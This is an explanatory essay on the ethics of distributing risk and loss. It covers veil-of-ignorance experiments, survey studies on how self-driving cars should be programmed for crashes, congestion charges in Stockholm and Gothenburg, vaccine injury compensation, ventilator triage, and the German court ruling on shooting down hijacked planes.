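Ex ante judgement doesn't always favour the higher total. Suppose a hospital can either save one patient's leg or remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death from each of a million people. If it saves the leg, about ten of the million will die. But ex ante, each of them can object only to a tiny risk, while the patient is certain to lose a leg without treatment. Tomlin notes that Otsuka uses Kamm's principle to explain why many small risks of death should not add up to outweigh one person's certain and serious harm. Ex post, the hospital should prevent the deaths, because about ten deaths outweigh the loss of one leg.

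On the ex ante view, a defender of the pill can tell the family of the person who dies that taking it was a good bet for that person too. But the view also seems to justify the survival lottery, which improves everyone's prospects. In 2015, Johann Frick proposed a test to separate the two cases. A policy passes only if each step in it is justifiable to each person at the time. Handing out the pills passes because no one ever has to harm a known individual. The lottery fails once the computer has drawn a number, because the person it picks now stands to lose their life.

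The trolley case can be considered before or after anyone knows who will die. In 1990 Thomson suggested that if workmen's places on the track are decided by lot, they would all benefit from a practice of turning trolleys towards the smaller number. FitzPatrick similarly argues that the bystander may turn the trolley because reasonable norms for sharing the risk of death in public spaces permit it. But by the time the bystander reaches the switch, he can see who will die. Someone who thinks a known victim can veto the sacrifice will therefore reject turning the trolley too, unless the danger to the five is enough by itself to justify it.

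### What people choose behind the veil

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) tested whether Harsanyi's question changes people's moral judgements. In the basic design, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being each person affected by a dilemma and said what they would selfishly want the decision-maker to do. They then judged the ordinary version of the dilemma, without the equal chances. A control group judged only the ordinary version.

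| Dilemma | Chance of being among those who gain | Choice that became more common |
|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 5 in 6 | Pushing the man |
| Hospital oxygen | 9 in 10 | Taking oxygen from one patient to save nine |
| Charity | 2 in 3 | Curing two people of blindness in India instead of one in the United States |
| Self-driving car | 9 in 10 | Requiring the car to kill its passenger to save nine pedestrians |

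The charity choice involved real money, since the researchers picked one participant at random and let that person's decision determine where $200 went (Suttie, 2019, *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions*). Greene told Suttie that the exercise only requires people to answer a question about their own interests and "doesn't require any warm fellow feeling for humanity".

The effect might have come from thinking about probabilities or other people's viewpoints rather than from impartiality. To test this, Huang and colleagues gave 735 people the car dilemma. Some imagined having a 1 in 10 chance of being the passenger, and others imagined a 9 in 10 chance. Both groups had to reason about odds and imagine being someone else, but only the first had an equal chance of being each of the ten people. That group was more willing to approve of the car that saved the nine.

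This comparison is imperfect because people with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger have a selfish reason to say the car should protect the passenger, and some may have stuck to that answer in the second stage. This would widen the gap even if the impartial exercise had little effect of its own. Huang and colleagues say their results rule out such anchoring as an explanation.

In *Moral Decision Making*, Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2021) raised a different objection, which Bruno and colleagues summarise: a participant who will probably be a pedestrian has a selfish reason to save the pedestrians. But Harsanyi's argument is supposed to rely on this self-interest, since a participant is more likely to be a pedestrian only because there are more pedestrians. In a related experiment, people had even odds of being the passenger or a pedestrian, and they still became more willing to minimise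 deaths.

Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that their findings further support ethical theories that judge acts by their consequences. The charity experiment is their most persuasive evidence, because Americans may favour other Americans without good reason, and the exercise asks them to set that preference aside.

It is less clear what bias the exercise removes in the Footbridge case. The bystander is in no danger and has no connection with any of the six, so participants in the control group were already judging as outsiders. The exercise replaces a question about what one person may do to another with a question about which gamble is better for oneself. A 5 in 6 chance of survival is equally attractive whether the trolley changes track, a man is pushed from a bridge or a surgeon kills someone for their organs. The exercise may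 therefore lead people to approve of the push either by removing a bias or by drawing their attention away from the act of pushing.

Paulo and Pölzler point out that in a single footbridge accident, a member of a society of 1,000 people would have a 5 in 1,000 chance of being saved by the push and a 1 in 1,000 chance of being killed by it. The push still improves that person's chance of survival, but by 0.4 percentage points instead of 67. A person could reasonably give up such a small gain in safety to live in a society where nobody is allowed to push them off a bridge.

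## Why do people praise self-driving cars that they would not buy?

Car buyers know that they will often be inside the car, whereas people behind a veil of ignorance don't know who they will be in a crash. Buyers might have to choose between a *utilitarian car*, programmed to minimise total deaths even if its own passengers die, and a *self-protective car*, programmed to protect its passengers first. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) asked Americans which kind was more moral and which they would buy. Their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, appeared in *Science* in 2016.

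### The six surveys

The researchers ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. *Driving on autopilot*, Science in the Classroom's annotated version of the article, gives a total of 1,928 participants.

In the first survey, a car must either hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its only passenger. Of 182 participants, 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. They also rated how manufacturers should program such cars, from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected cars to minimise casualties in practice.

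The second survey varied the number of pedestrians from 1 to 100. When killing the passenger would save only one pedestrian, 23% approved. Approval rose with the number saved, although the number of lives at stake made no difference in some of the trolley studies.

In the third survey, some participants imagined a relative in the car with them. They still rated the sacrifice as moral on average, but less so than people who imagined riding alone. When asked how likely they were to buy each kind of car, they gave a median answer of 19 out of 100 for a utilitarian car and only 50 for a self-protective one.

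The fourth survey helps explain the reluctance. Participants divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to own, but only 33 as a car to buy. A car that would kill one pedestrian to save ten people scored highly on all three. People were therefore willing to buy a car that would sacrifice one person for ten if that person was a pedestrian rather than themselves.

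### Why this is a social dilemma

An invented example shows how sensible purchases can make everyone less safe. In a city of a million people, everyone owns a self-driving car and everyone also walks. Once a year, a car has to kill either its only passenger or ten pedestrians. Everyone is equally likely to be in any of the eleven positions. The table gives one person's yearly risk of dying in such a crash, in chances per million.

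| The person's own car | Everyone else's cars are self-protective | Everyone else's cars are utilitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protective | 10 | 0 |
| Utilitarian | 11 | 1 |

A self-protective car lowers its owner's risk by 1 in a million, whatever other people buy. But each person's risk is 10 in a million if everyone buys a self-protective car, compared with 1 in a million if everyone buys a utilitarian one. The choice between the cars therefore meets both of Dawes's conditions for a social dilemma.

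The example assumes that people walk as much as they ride. Someone who never walks gains nothing from other people's utilitarian cars and would be worse off if the law required everyone to have one.

### Why regulation might cost lives

In the pot game, a selfish player has good reason to vote for a rule that makes everyone contribute. Bonnefon and colleagues found little support for a similar rule about cars. In their fifth survey, participants were more willing to let the law require sacrifices from algorithms than from human drivers, but average support was below 50 out of 100 for both.

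In the sixth survey, people rated how likely they were to buy a self-driving car. The median likelihood was 21 if the government required cars to minimise casualties, and 59 if it did not. The 21 is close to the 19 for a utilitarian car in the third survey, so a guarantee that other cars would follow the same rule doesn't seem to have made people much keener to own one.

One reason may be that a rule for self-driving cars applies only to the people who use them. Someone who keeps an ordinary car avoids the risk of being sacrificed under that rule, and is still safer as a pedestrian when others switch to utilitarian cars.

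This is also why regulation could increase deaths. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in the city. Self-driving cars would reduce this to 10, plus the deaths in the yearly dilemma, for a total of 20 with self-protective cars and 11 with utilitarian ones.

If a rule requiring utilitarian cars delays the switch to self-driving cars by a year, 100 people die that year instead of 20. The rule then saves 9 lives a year, so it takes almost nine years to make up for the 80 extra deaths. If the dilemma arises only once every ten years, the delay causes 89 extra deaths and the rule saves 0.9 lives a year, so it takes about 99 years to make up for them.

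The case against regulation is therefore strongest if these crashes are very rare and the rule puts buyers off for a long time. The surveys don't measure how rare the crashes are or how long buyers would stay away. A rating of 21 on a slider doesn't mean that 21% of people would buy the car, and none of the respondents could buy one.

The participants were Americans who did online tasks for small payments, and they don't represent the whole country. The scenarios also told them exactly who would die, which no buyer could know. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledged that the public was only starting to think about the issue and might change its mind. But real purchases might show a larger gap between the cars people praise and the cars they buy, since people tend to overstate how much they would give up for others.

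### Does the gap disappear when buyers think as pedestrians?

Later studies found similar gaps. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* (Mayer, Bell and Buchner, 2021) cites research by Liu and Liu in which people were more willing to use self-protective cars and to pay extra for them. *Towards Developing Socially Compliant Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a 2023 online study by Joo and Kim in which participants rated utilitarian programming as more ethical and better for society, but their personal preferences did not match these ratings.

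Martin, Kusev and colleagues (2017), in *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles*, suggested that the gap between the cars people praised and the cars they would buy arose because the original surveys described the crash only from the passenger's perspective. Car buyers are also pedestrians, but may not think of this when answering.

In *Autonomous Vehicles*, Martin, Kusev and van Schaik tested the idea by giving 300 people an imaginary £50,000 to divide between a car that would swerve to save ten pedestrians and one that would stay on course to save its passenger. One group read that they were the passenger, while a second read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. The third and fourth groups read the same two versions about a stranger called Sam.

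| Who is in the scenario | Described as the passenger | Could be passenger or pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | £10,040 less for the utilitarian car | £30,027 more |
| Sam | £10,640 more | £32,813 more |

Participants who thought of themselves only as the passenger spent about £20,000 on the utilitarian car and £30,000 on the self-protective one. Those who could be either the passenger or someone outside the car spent about £40,000 on the utilitarian car and £10,000 on the self-protective one. A second experiment with 300 people produced much the same pattern.

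These results show that the description strongly affects what people say they would buy, but the new description also changes the choice. Someone who might be one of the ten pedestrians has a selfish reason to want the approaching car to swerve. But a buyer's choice mostly affects their safety inside their own car, while their safety on foot depends on other people's choices. In the invented city, a self-protective car still lowers its owner's risk, even though the owner also walks. The experiment may therefore reveal more about which cars people want everyone to have than about which they would choose for themselves.

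### Passengers, pedestrians and onlookers

Mayer and colleagues assigned German participants the role of passenger, pedestrian or observer, and asked whom a self-driving car should sacrifice. In two experiments with 690 people in total, the car carried one passenger and threatened one, two, five or ten pedestrians. People in the passenger's role were always the least willing to sacrifice the passenger, and people in the pedestrian's role were the most willing. But people in all three roles became more willing as the number of pedestrians rose. In the second experiment, even most people in the passenger's role would sacrifice the passenger to save two or more pedestrians.

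Two further experiments involved a car with several passengers and one pedestrian on the road. Support for sacrificing the pedestrian grew with the number of passengers. In the first experiment, even participants in the pedestrian's role came to favour this, though less strongly than the others.

When one life was at stake on each side, most participants chose to sacrifice the passenger, whereas only 23% of the Americans in the 2015 survey had approved of this. The wording may explain part of the difference. The American question contrasted staying on course with swerving, while the German one was whether to "sacrifice" the passenger or the pedestrian, so neither of its options sounded like doing nothing.

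Participants might have offered to die only because it looks good. Mayer and colleagues tested this with an indirect questioning technique, which hides each person's answer. One such technique, the *crosswise model*, pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December." People say only whether they agree with both or neither, or with exactly one. If a share *p* of people agree with the harmless statement and a share *s* with the sensitive one, the share who answer "both or neither" is

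*sp* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *p*).

Researchers can look up *p* in birth statistics and calculate *s*. If *p* is 1/6 and 37% answer "both or neither", *s* is about 70%, although nobody has revealed their own view. Mayer and colleagues found no sign that a wish to look good explained people's willingness to sacrifice themselves.

The pattern is similar when people experience the dilemma in virtual reality. According to Mayer and colleagues, *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers* (Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues, 2019) found that participants in the pedestrian's position preferred the passenger to die, but that participants in both positions agreed on saving the larger number. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* found across seven studies that people tended to protect the side they had been told to imagine themselves on.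 Asking them to think as observers didn't necessarily remove the bias.

Onlookers also care whether a human or an AI makes the decision. In *Permissibility, Moral Emotions, and Perceived Moral Agency in Autonomous Driving Dilemmas*, Dong, You and Li (2025) presented participants with crash dilemmas in which they had no personal stake. The utilitarian choice sacrificed a pedestrian in one experiment and the driver in the other. People generally preferred the utilitarian choice in both, but they would rather leave the decision to a human driver than to an AI.

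Bodenschatz (2025), in *Navigating the social dilemma of autonomous systems*, considers a compromise in which the car chooses at random between saving its user and saving the others. With one passenger and ten pedestrians, a car that gives each side an even chance kills 5.5 people on average, compared with 1 if it always swerves and 10 if it never does. The passenger gains an even chance of survival, but 4.5 more people die on average than if the car always swerved. This compromise might persuade some people to buy a car they would otherwise reject, but it saves lives only if the alternative is cars that always protect their passengers or a longer wait for safer cars.

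### The Moral Machine and majority opinion

According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, the Moral Machine website collected 40 million responses to crash dilemmas from 233 countries and territories. In each dilemma, visitors chose between two accidents. The accidents varied in nine ways, such as the victims' number, age and sex. The researchers compared choices across many pairs to estimate how much each feature mattered. Visitors strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. They weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers.

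The website forced people to choose between victims even if they thought that age or sex should not count. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating both groups equally. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but when they could choose equal treatment, 97.9% did.

The Moral Machine's creators replied that this option was more attractive partly because it didn't mention killing. In a second study, Bigman and Gray reworded the third option so that the car would decide whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by at least 16 percentage points on half the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

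The evidence is less clear on whether people also want cars to ignore the number of lives at stake. The Moral Machine's creators say that whether to save more people was the only question on which equal treatment was not the most common answer. Hölzer reads the supplementary data from the second study as showing the opposite, with 81.6% for equal treatment and 17.9% for saving more people. More than half a million people used the Moral Machine's own sliders, which let them give equal weight to both sides, and their answers showed a strong preference for saving more lives.

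Even a clear majority may not settle how to program a car. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, argue that a survey can show what people prefer but not whether they are right. If most people in a country valued an ethnic minority's lives less, a car that followed their preferences would do the same. Leaving ethnicity out of the survey would prevent this, but that is a moral decision the survey can't justify. People can accept this argument and still think public opinion should influence the rules within moral limits.

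In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) found a different problem with one proposal for combining the Moral Machine answers. The proposal represents each person's priorities as an arrow, whose direction depends on how much weight they give each feature of a crash, and then averages the arrows. In a simplified model with two groups, the share of disputes that the minority wins is the angle between the majority's arrow and the average, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows.

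Suppose the minority is 30% of the population. If the groups' arrows are 90 degrees apart, the average is about 23 degrees from the majority's arrow, so the minority wins about 26% of disputes. If they are 150 degrees apart, it wins only about 13%. The more the groups disagree, the further the minority's influence falls below its share of the population.

The majority can do still better by exaggerating its priorities. Feffer and colleagues show that whatever the minority reports, the majority can report priorities that make the average exactly what it wants. When neither group would gain by changing its report, the majority wins every dispute.

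### From choosing victims to distributing risk

Crash dilemmas assume that the outcome of each manoeuvre is known. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) points out that real cars have to act on probabilities. A car might calculate a 90% chance that there is a pedestrian ahead and a 70% chance that a pedestrian there would run into the road, which gives a 63% chance that someone will run out.

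A planner based on risk management multiplies the probability of each bad event by its severity, adds up the results for each manoeuvre and chooses the manoeuvre with the lowest total. Goodall takes an example from a Google patent, in which a truck blocks a self-driving car's view of a traffic light. Moving to the left lane would give the car a better view but expose people to several risks.

| What could happen | Severity | Probability | Risk |
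|---|---|---|---|
| The truck hits the car | 5,000 | 0.01% | 0.5 |
| An oncoming vehicle hits the car | 20,000 | 0.01% | 2 |
| A vehicle hits the car from behind | 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 |
| The car hits a pedestrian who runs out | 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 |

The possible loss of useful sensor information adds 1.5, for a total of 8. The car should move only if the better view is worth more than that. The severity figures here are illustrative, but somebody has to choose the real ones, and they determine how much danger to a passenger can outweigh danger to a pedestrian.

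The same method can compare deaths with small inconveniences. Goodall cites American government guidance from 2015 that valued preventing a death at $9.4 million and saving an hour of someone's travel time at $13.30. By those figures, one death is as bad as about 707,000 lost hours, or a million people each losing 42 minutes. A planner that uses these figures applies the kind of aggregation that Norcross found in speed limits.

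A lower total risk can also be unfairly distributed. Goodall describes another patent, in which a car driving between a large truck and a small car moves towards the small car to minimise total risk. Over millions of miles, people in small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer, though nobody asked the people in small cars for their consent.

One way to prevent this is to limit the risk to each person. In the following invented example, each person's risk is again probability times severity, so a risk of 6 could be a 0.06% chance of a crash with a severity of 10,000.

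| Position in the lane | Passenger | Driver of small car | Truck driver | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the small car | 2 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| In the middle | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| Near the truck | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |

A planner that minimises total risk drives near the small car. If nobody's risk may exceed 5, the planner must stay in the middle, which protects the small car's driver but raises the total risk from 9 to 10.

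If every available manoeuvre exceeds the cap, the planner needs another rule to choose between them. This happens in the dilemma with one passenger and ten pedestrians, where someone is certain to die either way. A cap on each manoeuvre also allows small risks to keep falling on the same people, unless the planner considers what happens over many journeys.

Goodall suggests giving extra weight to deaths that are close to certain. For example, a planner could square each person's probability of death before adding them up. One certain death would then count as 1, while a 10% risk to each of ten people would count as 0.1 in total, although each option causes one death on average. This gives special protection to a person who is almost certain to die, but it could also lead the planner to choose an option that causes more deaths if that option spreads the risk widely enough.

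Minimising total harm can penalise people for being careful. Goodall notes that a car programmed to do this, if forced to hit one of two motorcyclists, would always hit the one wearing a helmet, who is more likely to survive. But strict rules can also go wrong. A car programmed above all to avoid other vehicles might speed up for a 1% chance of missing one, even when braking would lead to a much milder crash.

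Hölzer thinks cars should brake by default instead of trying to steer around a crash. Current systems can't reliably recognise age, sex or social status, and can't always count the people ahead, so they can't always apply a rule to save the larger group.

### What the rules allow

An ethics commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published guidelines in 2017. As Mayer and colleagues summarise them, they neither require nor forbid sacrificing a few people to protect many. But a car must not sacrifice people who did not create the traffic risk, such as pedestrians, to save those who did, such as its passengers. So it must not swerve onto a pavement and kill a bystander to save five passengers, although many participants in Mayer and colleagues' research would have accepted this. The rule is less clear about pedestrians already in the car's path, since hitting them may not count as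 sacrificing them.

In 2020 a European Commission expert group, chaired by Bonnefon, doubted that regulators could specify the right behaviour for every unavoidable crash. It recommended judging cars by how fairly they distribute risk during ordinary driving.

Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving gives human life priority over other interests and forbids cars to weigh lives by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 approval rules for fully automated vehicles contain the same ban. They also forbid ranking the protection of people outside the car below that of people inside it. This appears to rule out the car that participants in the 2015 surveys preferred to buy, one that protects its passengers at all costs. It does not require a car to kill its passenger to save ten pedestrians.

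Manufacturers have a commercial reason to favour passengers. *All things equal*, a study of autonomous vehicle experts, reports that Mercedes-Benz announced it would put the safety of the people in its cars first. After criticism in 2016, its parent company Daimler said that neither programmers nor automated systems were entitled to weigh the value of human lives.

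## What makes a public policy acceptable to those who lose by it?

Some policies, such as rules for self-driving cars, can do good overall and still leave some people worse off. Governments often judge such policies by *cost-benefit analysis*. They value each gain and loss in money and favour the policy if the total gains exceed the total losses.

### Winners who could pay the losers

In 1939, the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks gave the usual justification for policies that leave some people worse off. A policy passes the *Kaldor-Hicks test* if the people who gain could fully compensate the people who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. A *Pareto improvement*, by contrast, makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off.

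Suppose 1,000 people drive into a city each morning, and the city introduces a toll of €2. After that, 800 keep driving and save time because the queues are shorter. For 100 of them the time saved is worth €5, and for the other 700 it is worth €1. The remaining 200 people switch to the bus and are each €1 worse off. The table ignores the cost of running the toll.

| Who | No compensation | City pays all 1,000 people €1 |
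|---|---|---|
| 100 drivers in a hurry | +€3 each | +€4 each |
| 700 other drivers | −€1 each | 0 |
| 200 people who take the bus | −€1 each | 0 |
| City budget | +€1,600 | +€600 |
| Total | +€1,000 | +€1,000 |

The toll passes the Kaldor-Hicks test without compensation, even though nine in ten of these people lose by it. The payment makes the toll a Pareto improvement. The city has to pay people whether or not they still drive, because refunding €1 of each toll would halve the toll, and some of the 200 would go back to their cars. A real city would also struggle to find out how much each person loses, since people would have a reason to exaggerate.

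The Kaldor-Hicks test differs slightly from the utilitarian one because it adds up money rather than welfare. If the 100 drivers in a hurry are rich and the others are poor, €3 may matter less to a winner than €1 does to a loser. Defenders of the test often reply that losers needn't be compensated each time, because over many policies most people will gain more than they lose. That is a fair answer only if the same people don't keep losing.

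### Congestion charges in Stockholm and Gothenburg

Stockholm tested a toll from January to July 2006. *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) describes a ring of 18 charging points around the inner city. Drivers paid €1 to €2 per crossing in either direction, depending on the time of day, up to €6 a day. Nights, weekends and a motorway that bypasses the centre were free. About 15% of crossings were exempt, including those by buses and foreign cars.

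The trial began badly, because the city's Social Democratic mayor had promised before the 2002 election that there would be no tolls. But traffic across the ring fell by about 22%, and congestion by 30% to 50%. In September 2006, 53% of the city's voters chose to keep the charges, which returned permanently in 2007. Polls asked residents how they would vote:

| When | Would vote for the charges |
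|---|---|
| Spring 2004 | 43% |
| Just before the trial | 34% |
| During the trial | 53% |
| December 2007 | 65% |
| Late 2013 | 72% |

Among the car owners who paid most often, support rose from a low of 15% to 53% in 2011. They may have found that the time they saved was worth the money, but this can't be the whole explanation, because support also fell and then recovered among people who had no car and paid nothing.

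Eliasson suggests several other reasons. The charges worked better than most people expected, and adapting was easier than they had feared. Drivers had cut about four times as many trips as they realised. People also tend to resist a change until it becomes normal. After the referendum, a new government earmarked the revenue for a new road around Stockholm, which may have reassured drivers that the charges were not an attack on car use. These changes came close together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

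Gothenburg, which had much less congestion, introduced a charge in 2013. Börjesson's *Long-Term Effects of the Swedish Congestion Charges* reports that the charge's benefits exceed its costs, but that most residents lose by it. So the charge passes the Kaldor-Hicks test much as the invented toll does. Many low-income commuters depend on their cars, and among car owners the charge takes a larger share of income from those who earn less.

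The city could have used the revenue to make up for this. Instead, most of it goes towards a rail tunnel that is expected to return only about 45 cents in benefits for each euro spent, mainly to commuters from other municipalities. In an advisory referendum in 2014, 55% voted to abolish the charge, but politicians kept it because they were relying on the revenue.

Support can also fall again. In 2016 Stockholm raised its peak charge by 75% and began charging on the bypass motorway. Most drivers can't have noticed any difference in their travel times, and support for the charges dropped to 60%.

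### Vaccination and compensation for injury

Many American states require children to have certain vaccines before they start school. Nearly all the children benefit, but a vaccine very occasionally causes a serious injury. An unvaccinated child gets much of the protection and none of the risk if almost everyone else at the school is vaccinated. The requirement therefore resolves a social dilemma, like the rule in the pot game that makes all four players contribute.

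States exempt children who can't safely get a vaccine, and many also exempt families with religious objections. These exemptions spare the people who would lose most or who object most, but a state can grant only a limited number, because preventing measles outbreaks takes a vaccination rate of about 95%. If 1% of children have a medical reason to go unvaccinated, only about another 4% can go unvaccinated before outbreaks become likely.

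The United States also compensates people for vaccine injuries. They petition a special court and don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. A tax on vaccines pays for the awards (Reiss, 2026, *Vaccine injury compensation program*). Suppose a vaccine seriously injures one person in a million, and each receives $500,000. A tax of 50 cents a dose would cover the awards. Everyone who has the vaccine then pays a little to compensate the few it harms, which brings the policy as close to a Pareto improvement as money can.

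According to Pearlman's *Report from the Department of Justice* (2025), the court decided 1,713 petitions from June 2024 to November 2025, and 1,452 of them (85%) ended in compensation. The government conceded 592 of those. Most of the others ended in settlements, which don't establish that the vaccine caused the injury. Only 6% of new petitions involved children, so school requirements probably account for few of the claims.

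These figures show that injured people can get compensation, but not that the prospect of compensation makes anyone more willing to be vaccinated. That prospect may do little to reassure parents whose omission bias makes them wary of vaccines, since no award would undo the harm to their child.

### Ventilators and trust in leaders

Compensation can't help a patient who dies because someone else got the ventilator, so doctors need a rule for choosing between patients that even those who lose might accept. *Lottery or Triage?* (Thomas, Roope and colleagues, 2025) reports that a widely cited article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* recommended saving as many lives as possible during the COVID-19 pandemic. For patients with similar chances, the article proposed a lottery instead of treating whoever arrived first.

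Germany was more cautious. Its Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 2021 that parliament had to protect disabled people if intensive care ran short, and parliament passed a statute in 2022. According to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025), doctors could consider only a patient's current chance of short-term survival, not disability, age or frailty. Two experienced doctors had to agree on each decision, and nobody could take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another. The last rule could lead to more deaths, since a patient who arrives later may have a much better chance of surviving.

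The court struck the statute down in 2025 after doctors complained that it restricted their freedom to practise. It held that the power to make such rules lay with the German states. It didn't decide whether the criteria were acceptable, and the duty to protect disabled people remains.

Public opinion does not clearly support ignoring age. When 525 people in Britain listed what should count in allocating ventilators, age was among their most frequent answers, along with general health and the prospect of recovery, according to *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?*

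A leader who says that younger patients should come first may lose people's trust. Everett, Colombatto and Crockett (2021) tested this with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants read about a leader who took one side in a pandemic dilemma. Three of the dilemmas were about whether to impose losses on some people for the greater good, by giving young people priority for ventilators, lifting a lockdown or making everyone carry a tracking device. The other two were about whether to send medicine or protective equipment wherever it would do the most good or keep it for the country's own citizens.

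| What the dilemma concerned | Trust in a leader who took the utilitarian side (1 to 7) | Trust in a leader who rejected it (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imposing losses on some people | 3.35 | 4.95 |
| Helping people impartially | 4.51 | 3.98 |

The analysis controlled for each participant's own view of the policy, so any tendency of people to trust leaders who agree with them shouldn't explain the whole difference. Bostyn and colleagues found such a tendency with partners in a game.

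Participants also voted for one of two leaders to take charge of a real donation to UNICEF, knowing that the winner could keep some of the money. The estimated chance of voting for the utilitarian leader was 21% after a dilemma about imposing losses and 50% after one about helping impartially. This result is less secure because the researchers excluded nearly half the participants for failing a comprehension test on the voting task, and a second analysis they had planned in advance did not reach their threshold for significance.

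Neither measure shows whether patients would accept the policy itself. A health minister might be right to prioritise patients with better prospects and still find people less willing to listen to the minister's advice on masks.

### The hijacked airliner

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Germany passed a law that let its defence minister order the air force to shoot down a passenger plane if someone was going to use it to kill people and there was no other way to prevent the attack. Six people who often flew challenged the law, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006).

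If a hijacked plane with 150 passengers is heading for a building with 2,000 people inside, shooting it down saves the 2,000, and the passengers lose only the last few minutes of their lives. This looks like the easiest case for adding up lives, if they can ever be added up.

The court rejected that reasoning. The passengers can't escape either the hijackers or the state, and a state that kills them to save others treats them as mere objects. The constitution protects their lives even if they might soon die anyway. The court also doubted that anyone on the ground could be certain they would die, since the situation on board might change within seconds.

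Defenders of the law had argued that people who board a plane accept that the state may shoot it down if hijackers take over. The court called this "an entirely preposterous fiction". It agreed that the state must protect the people in the building, but only by means the constitution allows.

The court described the passengers as a means of saving others, but they are not a means by the test Thomson proposed in 1985, since shooting down the plane would work just as well if their seats were empty. The court seems to have objected more broadly to the state deciding to kill innocent people whom it also has a duty to protect. It had no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning back. But the law was void even for those planes, because the constitution did not let the armed forces use military weapons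 in such an emergency.

The ruling limits what parliament may authorise in advance. The court did not decide whether a minister who gave the order anyway would be guilty of a crime, or whether citizens might have to give up their lives to prevent the destruction of the state.

### Which devices have evidence behind them?

Experience of a policy's benefits is the best-supported explanation for why people accept it. Eliasson cites a comparison of Stockholm, Helsinki and Lyon in which only residents' experience of living with a congestion charge could explain the much higher public support in Stockholm.

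Evidence from New York, which introduced a $9 toll for lower Manhattan in January 2025, is weaker. According to Streetsblog Mass' *Globe/Suffolk Poll Confirms That Fewer Drivers Would Clog City's Roadways* (2026), statewide support among voters was 29% the month before the toll began and 33% in March, a small change that may partly reflect different poll questions. By March, city voters favoured keeping the toll by 42% to 35%. Suburban voters still wanted to end it by 48% to 30%, as Mass Transit's *NY* reports. Experience of a policy may do less to persuade people who benefit little from it.

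Exemptions clearly change what people do. Stockholm at first exempted cars that could run on alternative fuels from its congestion charges, and their share rose from 3% in 2006 to 15% in 2009, though other incentives helped. Whether exemptions win support is less clear. In 2006, politicians thought the public would accept the charges only if the bypass stayed free, but nobody tested this.

An exemption can also make a policy less fair. Börjesson found that Swedes with company cars could make private trips without paying the charge or any tax on the benefit. Three quarters of these drivers were in the top three of eleven income classes. The government changed the tax rules in 2018.

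Most people don't seem to like deciding by lottery, even though it gives everyone an equal chance and leaves no room for favouritism. Thomas and colleagues asked 15,380 people in 14 countries about a clinic with 500 doses of vaccine for 1,000 nurses. Half the participants read that the clinic would draw names at random, and rated this 37 out of 100 on average. The rest read that independent doctors would choose the nurses who would benefit most, and rated this 61 on average. The doctors' choice scored higher in every country.

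That comparison doesn't show what people want when everyone would benefit equally. In an earlier experiment that Thomas and colleagues describe, Dutch students had to decide which of two patients would get the hospital bed they both needed. Most thought the patients equally deserving, but only 17% chose to toss a coin.

Taking turns may be more popular when the losses are small enough to share. Some of the participants studied by Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues used the second round of shocks to spread the pain. A city can rotate power cuts between districts in the same way, but turn-taking is impossible when the loss is death.

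The case for compensation, and for consent before the outcome is known, rests mainly on argument. Losers who are paid are no longer losers, which is a good reason to pay them whether or not it makes the policy popular. Consent is harder to obtain. A policy may improve everyone's prospects at that stage, so everyone would have had reason to agree to it, but the German court refused to treat imagined agreement as real. Stockholm asked its voters, but 47% said no, and a majority can't consent on their behalf.

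### Can losers block too much?

Giving way to people who lose by a policy can be expensive. If everyone who lost by the hypothetical toll had a veto, any one of 900 people could block a gain of €1,000 a day to avoid losing €1, or could demand far more than €1 for agreeing. Small groups with a lot to lose also organise more easily than large groups whose members each gain a little.

One reply is that the city can compensate people without giving them a veto, by paying its best estimate of what they lose rather than whatever they ask. It can also let them vote after a trial of the policy. If Stockholm had voted just before its trial, when support was 34%, the charges would probably have failed. Holding the trial first let voters judge the actual losses instead of the ones they feared.

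The Swedish cases also show that the losers can be a majority, as they were in Gothenburg, where politicians overruled them. Around Stockholm, some neighbouring municipalities held their own referendums, but only where polls already showed a majority against the charges. If all the votes had been counted together, the charges would have lost. Whether a policy goes ahead can therefore depend on who may vote.

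This reply doesn't work when the loss is a life, because no payment could make up for it. The German court in effect gave the passengers a veto, however many people are in the building. The people in the building lose by the ruling and can ask why their lives should count for less. The court's answer is that the state would be killing the passengers but only failing to save the people in the building. The ruling therefore depends on the distinction between killing and letting die that Foot and Thomson argued about.

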